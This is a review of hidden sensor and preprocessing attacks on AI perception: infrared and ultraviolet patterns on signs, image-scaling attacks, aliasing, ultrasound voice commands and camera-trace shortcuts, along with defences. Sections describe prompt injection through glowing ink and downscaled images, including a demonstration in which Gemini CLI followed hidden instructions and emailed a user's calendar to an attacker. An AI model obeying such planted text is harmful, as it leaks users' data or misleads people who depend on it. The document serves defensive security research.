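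Zimmer and colleagues made targeted attacks possible by lighting the sign with a detailed infrared pattern instead of a single laser spot. Infrared gives an attacker less control over colour than a visible projector, because it mostly changes the red values in the picture. But the pattern can cover the whole sign, so the attacker can choose from many arrangements of light and dark patches.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded outdoors. The figures for the stationary tests are the share of ten patterns that worked, while those for the moving car are the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded. The two are therefore not directly comparable, and the higher figures for the moving car do not mean that driving helps the attacker.

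| Intended error | Stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read a speed limit as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Read any sign as another | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Fail to detect a sign | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These errors can last through most of a car's approach. In one 163-frame video, the software gave the intended wrong label in all but one frame. A check for sudden label changes, which can catch some rolling-shutter attacks, would have found almost no changes to flag.

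Bright surroundings weaken both infrared and visible patterns. The researchers ran the stationary tests at around 1,000 lux and could produce clearly visible patterns in the recordings only up to about 1,100 lux. That covers a wider range of conditions than the visible projections of Lovisotto and colleagues, but the limit is still far below direct sunlight. Car headlights made no significant difference, because regulations limit how much light they may shine upwards onto a sign.

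The attacker needs to query a sign-reading model, but not necessarily the one in the car. In simulation, Zimmer and colleagues prepared patterns for one classifier and tried them on three others with different designs. Depending on the pair of models, about 56% to 77% of the patterns still caused an error. The attacks were untargeted, so these results do not show how often a chosen wrong label would carry over to another model.

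### Infrared patterns on a spinning display

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an infrared attack that someone can change or switch off remotely. The researchers placed a spinning display in front of a traffic sign. Shops advertise with similar displays in visible light, and the eye blends the moving lamps into a picture that seems to float in the air. People cannot see the infrared version's light, but a camera can blend its lamps into a bright disc or another simple shape.

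The camera records the complete shape only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn of the display:

$$t_{\text{exposure}} \ge \frac{1}{f_{\text{rotation}}}$$

For a daylight exposure of one millisecond, the display would have to turn 1,000 times a second. The attack therefore suits dawn and night, when exposures are longer. These are also the conditions in which a carmaker benefits most from leaving out the infrared filter.

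The study covered 12 models and distances of 5 to 20 metres. The researchers prepared the attack using two of the models, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small. With a stop sign in indoor daytime tests, ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and ConvNeXt small did so in 41% to 100% of frames.

Distance strongly affected the other ten models. At 15 metres, eight of them misread or missed the stop sign in at least 70% of frames. At 5 metres, most made no errors. A correct reading at that distance may be of little use, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers five metres in about 0.4 seconds and could not stop in time.

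The remaining two models were much harder to fool. When trained on German traffic signs, ConvNeXt base, a larger relative of one of the models used to prepare the attack, misread the stop sign in at most 22.5% of frames. Faster R-CNN failed with only one of the two shapes tested, and only at 20 metres. The attack may therefore fail on a particular car even though it worked on many models.

At night, with car headlights pointing at the signs, ResNet-50 misread every frame. With one of the shapes, ConvNeXt small misread the stop sign in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres and 7.3% at 20 metres, because the camera's exposure was too short to capture the shape accurately. Traffic signs reflect headlights strongly, so the exposure can be too short even at night.

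In a driving test, the researchers mounted a camera in a car and approached a speed-limit sign in an indoor car park at no more than 10 km/h. They repeated the drive five times and ran the videos through seven classifiers. The share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%, and five of the classifiers misread at least 58% of frames in every run. No driving software acted on the labels, so the test does not show what a car would have done.

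With the lamps off and the display still spinning, the models read nearly all the signs correctly, so the infrared light caused the errors rather than the moving blades. If the attacker had switched the lamps off, an inspector could run the same camera past the same sign and find nothing wrong.

The display is not entirely hidden from people. Kühr and colleagues describe it as nearly transparent when it spins, but they did not test whether passers-by would notice it. Someone close to the sign might see or hear the device spinning without seeing its pattern. The researchers also built a version in visible colours that caused errors, so the main purpose of the infrared is to hide the pattern from people.

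### Blocking filters and night vision

A filter that blocks near-infrared light removes the signal before it reaches the sensor. Kühr and colleagues tested this with two cameras that had the same type of sensor, only one of which had a filter. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small misclassified every image from the unfiltered camera. The display's pattern did not appear in images from the filtered camera, and both models classified all of them correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%.

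The filter works regardless of which model reads the sign. It should also protect against the infrared attacks by Wang, Sato, Zimmer and their colleagues, but it has no effect on projections in visible light.

Filtering out infrared light also makes the camera's picture darker at night. None of these studies measured how many pedestrians or obstacles a car would miss because of the filter, so it remains unclear whether the protection is worth the loss of light. The loss probably matters more for some tasks than others. Traffic signs reflect headlights well, and their meaning depends partly on colour, which unfiltered infrared distorts. A pedestrian in dark clothing outside the headlight beam is harder to see, so the extra light may matter more there. A carmaker could therefore use a filtered camera for signs and traffic lights and an unfiltered one to detect people and obstacles, though this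 would add cost.

Many security cameras have a movable filter that blocks infrared by day and moves aside at night. In a car, this would give accurate colours in daylight but leave the camera vulnerable after dark, when the spinning display works best. Zimmer and colleagues mention new sensor designs intended to give accurate colours by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night, but these would also be vulnerable after dark.

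Carmakers can't easily add filters to cars they have already sold. The car can instead check the camera's reading against a map, as with rolling-shutter attacks. In their 2024 review, Kühr and colleagues also point to roadside units that send information digitally, but found that researchers had barely explored the units' security benefits. Zimmer and colleagues point out that even a correct map may not prevent all harm. If the map gives a limit of 80 km/h and the camera reads 20, the car will probably brake, which may be what the attacker wanted.

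### Software that looks for infrared

General defences against altered images gave limited protection. Zimmer and colleagues tried adversarial training and smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a value based on its surroundings. In simulation, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time without a defence. Smoothing cut this to between 62% and 68%, and adversarial training cut it to 63%. Adversarial training had done far better against visible projections, but those projections had been prepared for models without adversarial training.

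PatchCleanser, another general defence, covers parts of an image in turn and checks whether the model's answer changes. It assumes that covering an attacker's patch will change the answer, while covering part of an ordinary picture will not. This assumption fails for traffic signs, because covering one digit of a speed limit can make it impossible to tell what the limit is. Sato and colleagues found that PatchCleanser gave wrong guarantees in at least 33.5% of cases.

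Methods designed for particular infrared attacks did better:

| What the software looks for | Attacked images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Features of reflected laser light | 96% | 6.7% |
| Too many separate shapes on a sign, stationary camera | 98% | 0% |
| Too many separate shapes on a sign, moving car | 75% | 3.4% |
| Bright white area with a magenta edge | 55% to 99% | 2 of about 27,000 |

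Sato and colleagues' method detects laser light by its speckle, a grainy texture that appears when the light reflects from a rough surface. Ordinary lamps do not produce it. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the method would flag about one clean image in 15, too many for a car that brakes or alerts the driver each time. It would probably miss the attack by Zimmer and colleagues, who used light without strong speckle.

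The researchers' own method counts the separate shapes that image-analysis software finds on a sign. An ordinary sign has few, and the infrared pattern adds many. In the stationary tests, the software treated a sign as suspicious if it had more than 22 shapes. For the moving car, the researchers lowered the limit to nine because some signs were up to 30 metres away and distant signs show less detail. They chose these limits using the same images on which they report the results, so the method could perform worse on new images. A car would also need a rule that works at every distance.

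The method from Kühr and colleagues detects attacks by the false colour of infrared in the camera image. The software looks for a white centre, where the display's pattern is too bright for the sensor to record its colour, surrounded by pixels that contain more red and blue than green. It detected 98.9% of the attacked images of a stop sign at night, but only 55.5% of the daytime images with one of the smaller displays.

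The two false alarms are encouraging, but 27,000 frames amount to only 15 minutes of video at 30 frames per second, and the clean images all showed the same few signs with the display switched off. A drive through a city at night would include many more bright, coloured lights, some of which might trigger false alarms. The false colour also differs between sensors, so a carmaker would have to adapt the method to each camera model.

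Each of these methods detects a side effect of one way of producing the infrared light. None of the studies tested its detector on the others' attacks, and an attacker who knows which side effect the software detects may be able to avoid it. A blocking filter does not have this weakness because it removes the infrared light itself.

### Text that appears under ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light lies beyond the violet end of the visible spectrum. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included it in a study of smart glasses that send pictures to a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about images. Such a model may treat writing in the scene as an instruction, which attackers can exploit through *prompt injection*. For example, an attacker could leave a note beside a staircase instructing the model to say that the way ahead is flat, and a blind person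 who relied on the answer could fall.

The researchers wrote some of their notes in fluorescent ink, which is invisible to both the wearer and the camera in ordinary light. Under an ultraviolet lamp, the ink glows in visible light and both can see it, so the attacker can control when the writing appears. In the infrared attacks, by contrast, the camera records something that the eye cannot see at all.

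A wearer could still miss the glowing text, for instance if they are looking elsewhere or have poor eyesight. Li and colleagues state that wearers do not notice such notes, but they do not report asking wearers what they saw. They also give no separate success rate for fluorescent ink, so it is unclear whether the ink works better than an ordinary printed note.

They also tested notes in Chinese and German. The wearer can see this text but may not understand it, while the model can read it and follow the instruction. A tester who looks only for invisible signals would miss this case.

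The physical tests used 12 models released in 2024 and 2025 and more than 200 photographs taken with Meta smart glasses. The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the attacker's intended answer in 66.7% of cases at a distance of one metre and 28.6% at 2.5 metres. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11.9% and 2.4% of cases, respectively. Newer models may respond differently.

The writing glows in visible light, so an infrared filter would not stop this attack. Li and colleagues instead propose software called TaCo-Guard, which finds all the text in a picture and uses a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction. It then blurs the suspicious pieces and leaves the rest, so the glasses can still read an exit sign. For Qwen3-VL-235B, TaCo-Guard cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 11% and 16% in three kinds of task: analysing a scene, giving directions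 and judging whether a path was safe. The software can only blur writing that it can read, and the researchers did not report separately how well it reads glowing ink.

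## Resizing images and resampling sound before the model

*Resampling* means converting an image or recording to a different number of samples. Software often resamples the input between the sensor and the model, which can cause aliasing just as a camera's first sampling can.

Many image models accept only one input size, which keeps them simple to design and quick to train. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) listed nine popular models, all with a fixed input size. Several took images of 224 by 224, or about 50,000 pixels, while a phone photograph has millions. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took images of 200 by 66 pixels, but the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them produced images ranging from 320 by 240 to 1928 by 1208. Shrinking the largest of those to fit leaves one pixel for every 176 in the original.

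Newer models often accept images of many sizes, but larger images take more computing, so services still shrink large uploads, as Anthropic does for Claude. Halving an image's width and height cuts its pixel count to a quarter.

### How resizing methods choose pixels

When software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, each pixel in the small picture stands for a block of 4 × 4 = 16 pixels in the original. *Nearest-neighbour* resizing copies one of the 16 and discards the other 15. When it shrinks an 896 by 896 picture to 224 by 224, 752,640 of the original 802,816 pixels have no effect on the result. A person looking at the original mostly sees those discarded pixels, so the small picture need not resemble what the person saw.

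*Bilinear* resizing calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest 2 × 2 pixels, and *bicubic* resizing uses the nearest 4 × 4. *Area* resizing averages the whole block, however large it is. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a limit on the share of original pixels that a method can use. If the method looks at a window *w* pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of *s* on each side, then

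$$\text{share used} \le \left(\frac{w}{s}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. This gives:

| Method | Window width | Shrunk fourfold per side | Shrunk eightfold per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area | *s* | 100% | 100% |

The 100% figure for bicubic resizing is a little misleading, because pixels near the centre of the window affect the result far more than those at its edge.

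Skipped pixels can cause errors in ordinary documents. If software shrinks a scanned page fourfold by nearest neighbour, a decimal point two pixels wide and two pixels high has a one in four chance of surviving, so a model could read 3.5 as 35. A vertical line one pixel wide has the same chance, and if it survives, it is four times too thick relative to the page. Area resizing would keep both marks, though much paler.

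The same resizing method can work differently in different software libraries. Quiring and colleagues inspected three widely used libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic windows at a fixed width, while Pillow widened them as the picture shrank, so that both methods took in every pixel. A developer who trains a model with one library and runs it with another may therefore give it noticeably different pictures under the same setting. Later versions of these libraries may behave differently.

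### Pictures that change when they shrink

An *image-scaling attack* uses a picture that looks like one thing at full size and another after shrinking. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), Xiao and colleagues discovered the attack in 2017. Unlike most adversarial examples, it exploits the resizing step rather than a weakness in the model. The model may correctly identify the shrunken picture it receives, but a person checking the full-size version sees a different image.

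In their 2019 paper, Xiao and colleagues showed that the default resizing methods in three popular frameworks for building models, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, were vulnerable. They also tested commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose resizing settings were not public, by hiding a sheep in 935 photographs of other subjects. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every photograph. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

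The researchers also describe how the attack could corrupt training data. People checking a collection of labelled photographs would see sheep labelled as sheep, but the shrunken copies would show wolves, so a model trained on them would learn to label wolves as sheep. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had done this. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* points out that a moderation system could also mark a picture as harmless when people can see restricted content in it.

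Quiring and colleagues found that the attack works because resizing ignores some pixels and gives others little weight. The more a picture shrinks, and the narrower the window of pixels used to calculate each new pixel, the fewer pixels determine the result and the easier it is to hide changes to them. They tested the attack on the VGG19 classifier with 600 pairs of pictures. The classifier recognised the hidden picture every time with every resizing method and library except Pillow's bilinear method, where it did so 87% of the time.

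Hiding the picture from people was harder. The researchers asked 36 participants what they could see in the altered images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed the hidden picture in most images that would shrink more than fivefold per side. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed it. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method gave no such protection because it still copied single pixels.

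Area resizing removes the imbalance. When each side of an image is reduced fourfold, each new pixel is the average of a block of 16. Changing one pixel in the block from black to white shifts that average by a sixteenth of the full range, whereas under nearest neighbour the same change can turn the new pixel from black to white. To turn a white block black, an attacker would have to blacken all 16 pixels, which a person would see. But traces of the attack can remain in the average and disrupt classification, even when they are too weak for the classifier to recognise the hidden picture.

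The researchers therefore also built a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing method would use with the median of its neighbours. An attacker would have to change about half the pixels in a neighbourhood to control the median. Even attackers who knew about the filter could not defeat it without leaving obvious marks. The filter's main drawback is that it is slow, because the computation for each new pixel grows with the square of the factor by which the image is shrunk.

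### Instructions that appear in the smaller image

When the model can act on what it reads, a hidden picture can do more than produce a wrong label. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that shrinking could reveal written instructions to AI assistants. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists the affected products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
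- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless. The program showed no preview, and the model received a smaller version in which instructions were legible. The model followed them and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address. Vertex AI Studio displayed the image only at its original full resolution, so even a careful user would not have seen the instructions.

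The theft also relied on a setting that let the assistant use Zapier's tools without asking the user. Trail of Bits had connected Zapier using the default configuration for its server, which marked the server as trusted in Gemini CLI. If confirmation had been switched on, the user could have refused the email.

Google did not consider this a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because the attack would work only if users overrode safety settings, according to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of news coverage. Both accounts can be true if the trust setting was a default in Zapier's setup, not in Google's program. But Google's reply addresses only the theft. Even with every confirmation switched on, the user and the model would still have seen different images.

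Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report in *Chameleon* that an attack that adapts to the model's responses succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed attacks. Tests that try only a fixed set of images may therefore underestimate the risk.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found that the success of hidden-text attacks depends heavily on how much the image shrinks. They tested 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels on four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden text in the smaller version but not at full size.

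| Size after shrinking | Reduction per side | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The four models had similar rates at the smallest size, from 54% to 63%. Few services would shrink an image to 64 by 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues describe that size as a stress test. The screenshot in Anthropic's example shrinks by a factor of only about 1.3 per side, less than any reduction in the table. Each model was also asked what text it could see, which probably made it more likely to find some.

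An AI system can also read an instruction without obeying it. When the researchers placed the images on web pages visited by AI agents, the agents noticed the hidden instructions more often, but only about 4% did what the attacker wanted. This rate is much less alarming than 58.75%, but an attacker who reached 1,000 such agents could still expect to control about 40.

These images seem to work differently from those of Xiao and colleagues. They contain large letter shapes within busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth, and shrinking them removes the fine texture but leaves the letters. This does not require aliasing, so a better resizing method might not prevent it. A person might also notice the letters, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim they are invisible.

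### False tones in resampled sound

Speech models commonly take 16,000 samples a second, while phones and computers usually record at 44,100 or 48,000, so software has to discard samples. The lower rate can only represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, and the software should remove everything above that first.

Suppose a recording at 48,000 samples a second contains a 22 kHz tone. The file represents the tone correctly because it is below the recording's limit of 24 kHz. If software then converts the file to 16,000 samples a second by keeping every third sample without filtering, the tone appears at |22 − 16| = 6 kHz. Nobody could hear the original tone, but anyone who played the converted file would hear a high whistle. An 18 kHz tone, which few people over 40 can hear, would appear at 2 kHz, among the frequencies of speech.

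Established audio libraries generally filter before they discard samples, so this error is most likely in code that skips samples without filtering first. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, the abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk by Trail of Bits researchers, names audio conversion as another possible route for hidden instructions but gives no example of an attack on a voice product.

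Resampling can also destroy a hidden signal. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested noise calculated to mislead an audio language model, an attack that does not depend on aliasing. Played directly from the file, the noise succeeded every time after resampling to 0.8 or 1.2 times the original rate, and never at 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 times. Resampling to 0.4 times the original rate would remove frequencies above 3.2 kHz, including some of the sounds that distinguish consonants. To work as a defence, resampling would therefore have to be drastic enough to risk harming ordinary speech recognition.

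### Ultrasound and microphone nonlinearity

The best-known inaudible attack on voice assistants has a different cause. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent voice commands by ultrasound above 20 kHz to systems including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana, Samsung S Voice and Huawei HiVoice. The assistants recognised the commands as speech.

This works because a microphone's circuits are slightly *nonlinear*, meaning that their output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches them. A simple model adds a small squared term to the ordinary response:

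$$y = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

Here *s* is the incoming sound, *y* is the output, and *a* and *b* are constants. When *s* contains two tones, squaring it produces a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, so tones at 30 and 31 kHz produce one at 1 kHz. Ultrasound that carries speech can likewise produce an audible-frequency copy of that speech inside the microphone.

*The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, describes ultrasonic commands as "aliased down" by the microphone. This phrase conflates aliasing with nonlinear distortion. An anti-aliasing filter prevents only aliasing, because nonlinearity produces the false speech before sampling, at the same frequencies as real speech. Engineers can tell the two effects apart by halving the ultrasound's amplitude, which halves an alias but cuts a tone produced by a squaring nonlinearity to a quarter.

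A filter could block the ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier, but *MetaGuardian* (2025) points out that changing commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice. It puts the usual range of these attacks at 16 to 40 kHz. Many younger adults can hear the lower end of that range.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sirens' Whisper* that inaudible speech could still influence commercial voice models, while 32 listeners did no better than chance at telling whether a recording contained it. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that sends ultrasound through solid materials, so it doesn't need a clear path through the air. They propose a defence that emits its own ultrasound to disrupt hidden commands without affecting normal speech.

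### Skipped positions inside neural networks

Proper resizing does not fully solve the problem, because many models resample the image again internally. A *convolutional network* moves small filters across an image and maps how strongly each position matches a pattern. To reduce computation, some layers keep only every second position. Five such steps shrink a map from 224 positions wide to 7.

If a layer skips positions without smoothing first, moving an object by one pixel can change the layer's output. Suppose a row of scores is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the layer keeps the larger score from each pair, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. If the picture moves sideways by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern has disappeared, although a person would not notice the movement.

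Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss, in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2019), showed that tiny shifts in an image can drastically change a network's answer. They attributed this partly to designs that ignore the sampling theorem. Training on shifted copies of images helped mainly with pictures that resembled the training data. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Richard Zhang added smoothing before the downsampling steps, which made several networks more stable under shifts and more accurate on ordinary photographs.

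Aliasing may also contribute to adversarial examples. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains that a pattern too fine for people to notice can turn into a coarse one when a network skips positions. Natural photographs contain little detail this fine, so a filter that blocks high frequencies can remove the pattern without much harm to the picture. Aliasing cannot explain every adversarial example, because the coloured stripes and projected patterns described earlier are already coarse, and the filter would not remove them.

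Many newer models are *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches instead of moving a filter across it in small steps. A one-pixel shift therefore changes the contents of every patch. But a transformer can record many numbers for each patch, so it can preserve detail that a convolutional network loses by keeping only every other position. A developer can't tell from the patch design alone whether a model's answers are stable, but can check by shifting test images one pixel at a time and comparing the results.

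### Filtering, size limits, previews and confirmation

Resizing with a proper filter is the most direct remedy for skipped pixels, and it also prevents accidental errors such as the lost decimal point. But Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of resizing method, because implementations vary and attacks are not limited to the three common methods. Quiring and colleagues give good evidence that averaging every pixel stops an attacker from secretly replacing one picture with another. However, inserting a short instruction does not require replacing the whole picture, and the large letters used by Zhao and colleagues may survive averaging. Filtering therefore seems worth having in every system, though not as the only defence.

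Developers can check their own resizing with test charts. Trail of Bits used checkerboards, concentric circles, bands, moiré patterns and slanted edges to identify which method a product used. A checkerboard of single pixels, shrunk fourfold, turns solid black or solid white with nearest neighbour resizing and an even grey with area resizing. Developers need more than one chart because bilinear resizing with a fixed window can also produce grey here. The four pixels it uses include two black and two white, even though it does not use the other 12 in each block.

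If a service refuses images larger than the model accepts, it never has to shrink them. Trail of Bits recommends this, and Anthropic's option to return an error instead of shrinking an image has the same effect. Xiao and colleagues thought such a rule suited sensors with a fixed format but not internet services, whose users upload pictures of many sizes. A looser limit could still help, because even bilinear resizing with a fixed window can use every pixel if uploads are at most twice the model's input width and height.

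Other software checks the image for signs of tampering. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, looks for inconsistencies between versions of an image at different scales. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had adapted once to the defence. It rejected none of the matched clean images. General changes to the input gave little protection. However, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that defences that process the input usually give only partial protection against attackers who keep adapting.

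Trail of Bits also recommends showing users the exact image that the model receives, even in command-line programs. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a preview would have exposed the instructions to a user who looked. The preview must be shown at its actual size. Xiao and colleagues found that web browsers can also reveal a hidden picture when they resize an image, so a browser that resizes the preview could show the user a different image from the one the model receives. The equivalent for sound would be to play back the converted recording, but few people would have time to check it. An agent that browses the web alone has no user to look at a preview.

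Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be limiting what the model can do. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending private data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. The talk at Black Hat Europe also proposed the *action selector pattern*, in which a model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. These measures work whether the instruction arrived through resizing, ultrasound or an ordinary printed note. They do not correct a wrong label or a misread number. Users who see many confirmation requests may also approve them without reading. A request is more useful if it states exactly what will happen, such as that the assistant will email the user's calendar to an unfamiliar address.

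## Camera and file traces that models learn to use

Ordinary photographs from a working camera can also contain a hidden input channel. Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on labelled examples, so the model can learn to use any cue that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If most pictures of birds came from one make of camera, faint traces of that camera would help a model to answer "bird". Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the task. A model that relies on the camera traces may fail when someone photographs a bird with a different camera.

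### Lens fringes and X-rays

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) found an early example by accident in their work for *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They gave a neural network two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first, hoping this would force it to recognise objects and their parts. They left a gap between the patches and shifted each one slightly at random to stop the network from following lines from one patch into the next.

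The network also used a cue created by the camera lens, which focuses each colour slightly differently. In some cameras, this makes the green part of the picture a little smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving thin green and magenta fringes. The network used these fringes to work out each patch's position relative to the lens. The researchers noticed the problem when the network treated patches with different contents as similar because they came from the same part of their photographs.

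To confirm the cause, they trained another network to locate single patches. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta, a change people could hardly see, raised the error to 0.321.

The cue can be much harder to identify in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from such images. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient from a racial group above a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from collections not used in training. Predictions based on age, sex, disease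 and build together scored at most 0.65. Some models still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers never found a specific feature that explained the results.

The way hospitals take X-rays may partly explain why models can predict race from them. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that technical settings, such as view direction, contribute a great deal. Models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos, and their predictions transferred poorly between institutions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes these predictions to other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

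A model that can identify race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose disease and then tested how much information about race it retained. The score was only 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from a second collection. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

There is clearer evidence that models use traces of the hospital in an X-ray. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes COVID-19 and pneumonia models that learned to recognise where an X-ray came from instead of signs of the disease.

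### What image encoders record about the camera

An *image encoder* turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which other software can use to classify the picture or find similar ones. Pictures with similar contents should have similar embeddings. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines whether embeddings also reveal how someone took or processed a picture.

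The researchers tested 47 encoders. Of these, 24 had learned to match pictures with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does, 11 had learned from labelled pictures, and 12 had learned from pictures alone. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict a setting from its embeddings.

| Setting | Options | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7% | Over 80% for the best caption-trained encoders |
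| Amount of sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | Over 80% for the best caption-trained encoders |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | Over 80% for the best caption-trained encoders |
| Resizing method | 4 | 25% | Well above guessing for the best encoders |
| Camera maker | 9 | 11.1% | Over 20% for every caption-trained encoder, over 30% for some |

The embeddings could also be used to predict the camera model, exposure time, aperture (the size of the lens opening), light sensitivity and focal length better than chance.

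The first four rows come from pictures that the researchers processed themselves. For the camera settings, they collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr. A photograph's subject can reveal its settings. For example, people often photograph birds with long lenses. The researchers therefore covered 95% of each picture, starting from the centre. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training set and the test set. Models still predicted the settings better than chance from the uncovered edges. They were more accurate with the whole picture visible, probably because the subject helped.

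A trace in the embedding matters more if it changes how software labels a picture's contents. Ramos and colleagues tested for this with a classifier that labels a picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection.

Suppose the test picture shows a cat and has compression setting A. In the first run, the cats in the collection also have setting A and the other animals have B. In the second run, the cats have B and the other animals have A. An encoder that responded only to content would do equally well in both runs. If compression also affects the embedding, the test picture's embedding will be closer to those of the dogs and foxes in the second run, because they share its setting. If the classifier is right 80% of the time in the first run and 70% in the second, compression has made a difference of 10 percentage points.

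Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, use two measures based on these tests. *Metadata prediction* is how accurately a simple classifier can predict a setting from the embedding. *Semantic prediction distraction* is the gap between the two runs:

$$\Delta = |A_{\text{matching}} - A_{\text{conflicting}}|$$

Here *A*<sub>matching</sub> is the accuracy when pictures with the correct label share the test picture's setting, and *A*<sub>conflicting</sub> is the accuracy when pictures with other labels share it instead. An encoder can do badly on one measure and well on the other. For example, if it recorded compression in a few numbers that hardly affect which pictures count as similar, its distraction score would be close to zero.

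In the 2025 tests, JPEG compression affected the encoders most, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the choice of resizing method had little effect. Encoders trained with captions were the most sensitive, and those trained only on images were the least.

Ramos and colleagues also gave the whole collection one compression setting and the test picture another, as an ordinary robustness test might. Accuracy fell only slightly, because the mismatch was the same for every label. A developer who ran only this test could conclude that compression was harmless. Few real collections would be divided as neatly as those in the matching and conflicting runs, but a particular picture could still happen to meet similar conditions.

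In a test with real cameras, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. The encoders then had to match a photograph to its partner from the other type of camera. All of them did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. One encoder that was otherwise almost perfect found the right partner less than 85% of the time. Some differences between the paired photographs may be visible to people, since the oldest camera dates from 2004 and the newest phone from 2023. The result is therefore better evidence that cameras affect embeddings than that people cannot see the differences responsible.

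### How camera settings become shortcuts

Stojnić and colleagues propose that encoders learn these traces because certain subjects tend to be photographed with certain camera settings. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football typically had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. Recognising the settings can therefore help a model predict the subject.

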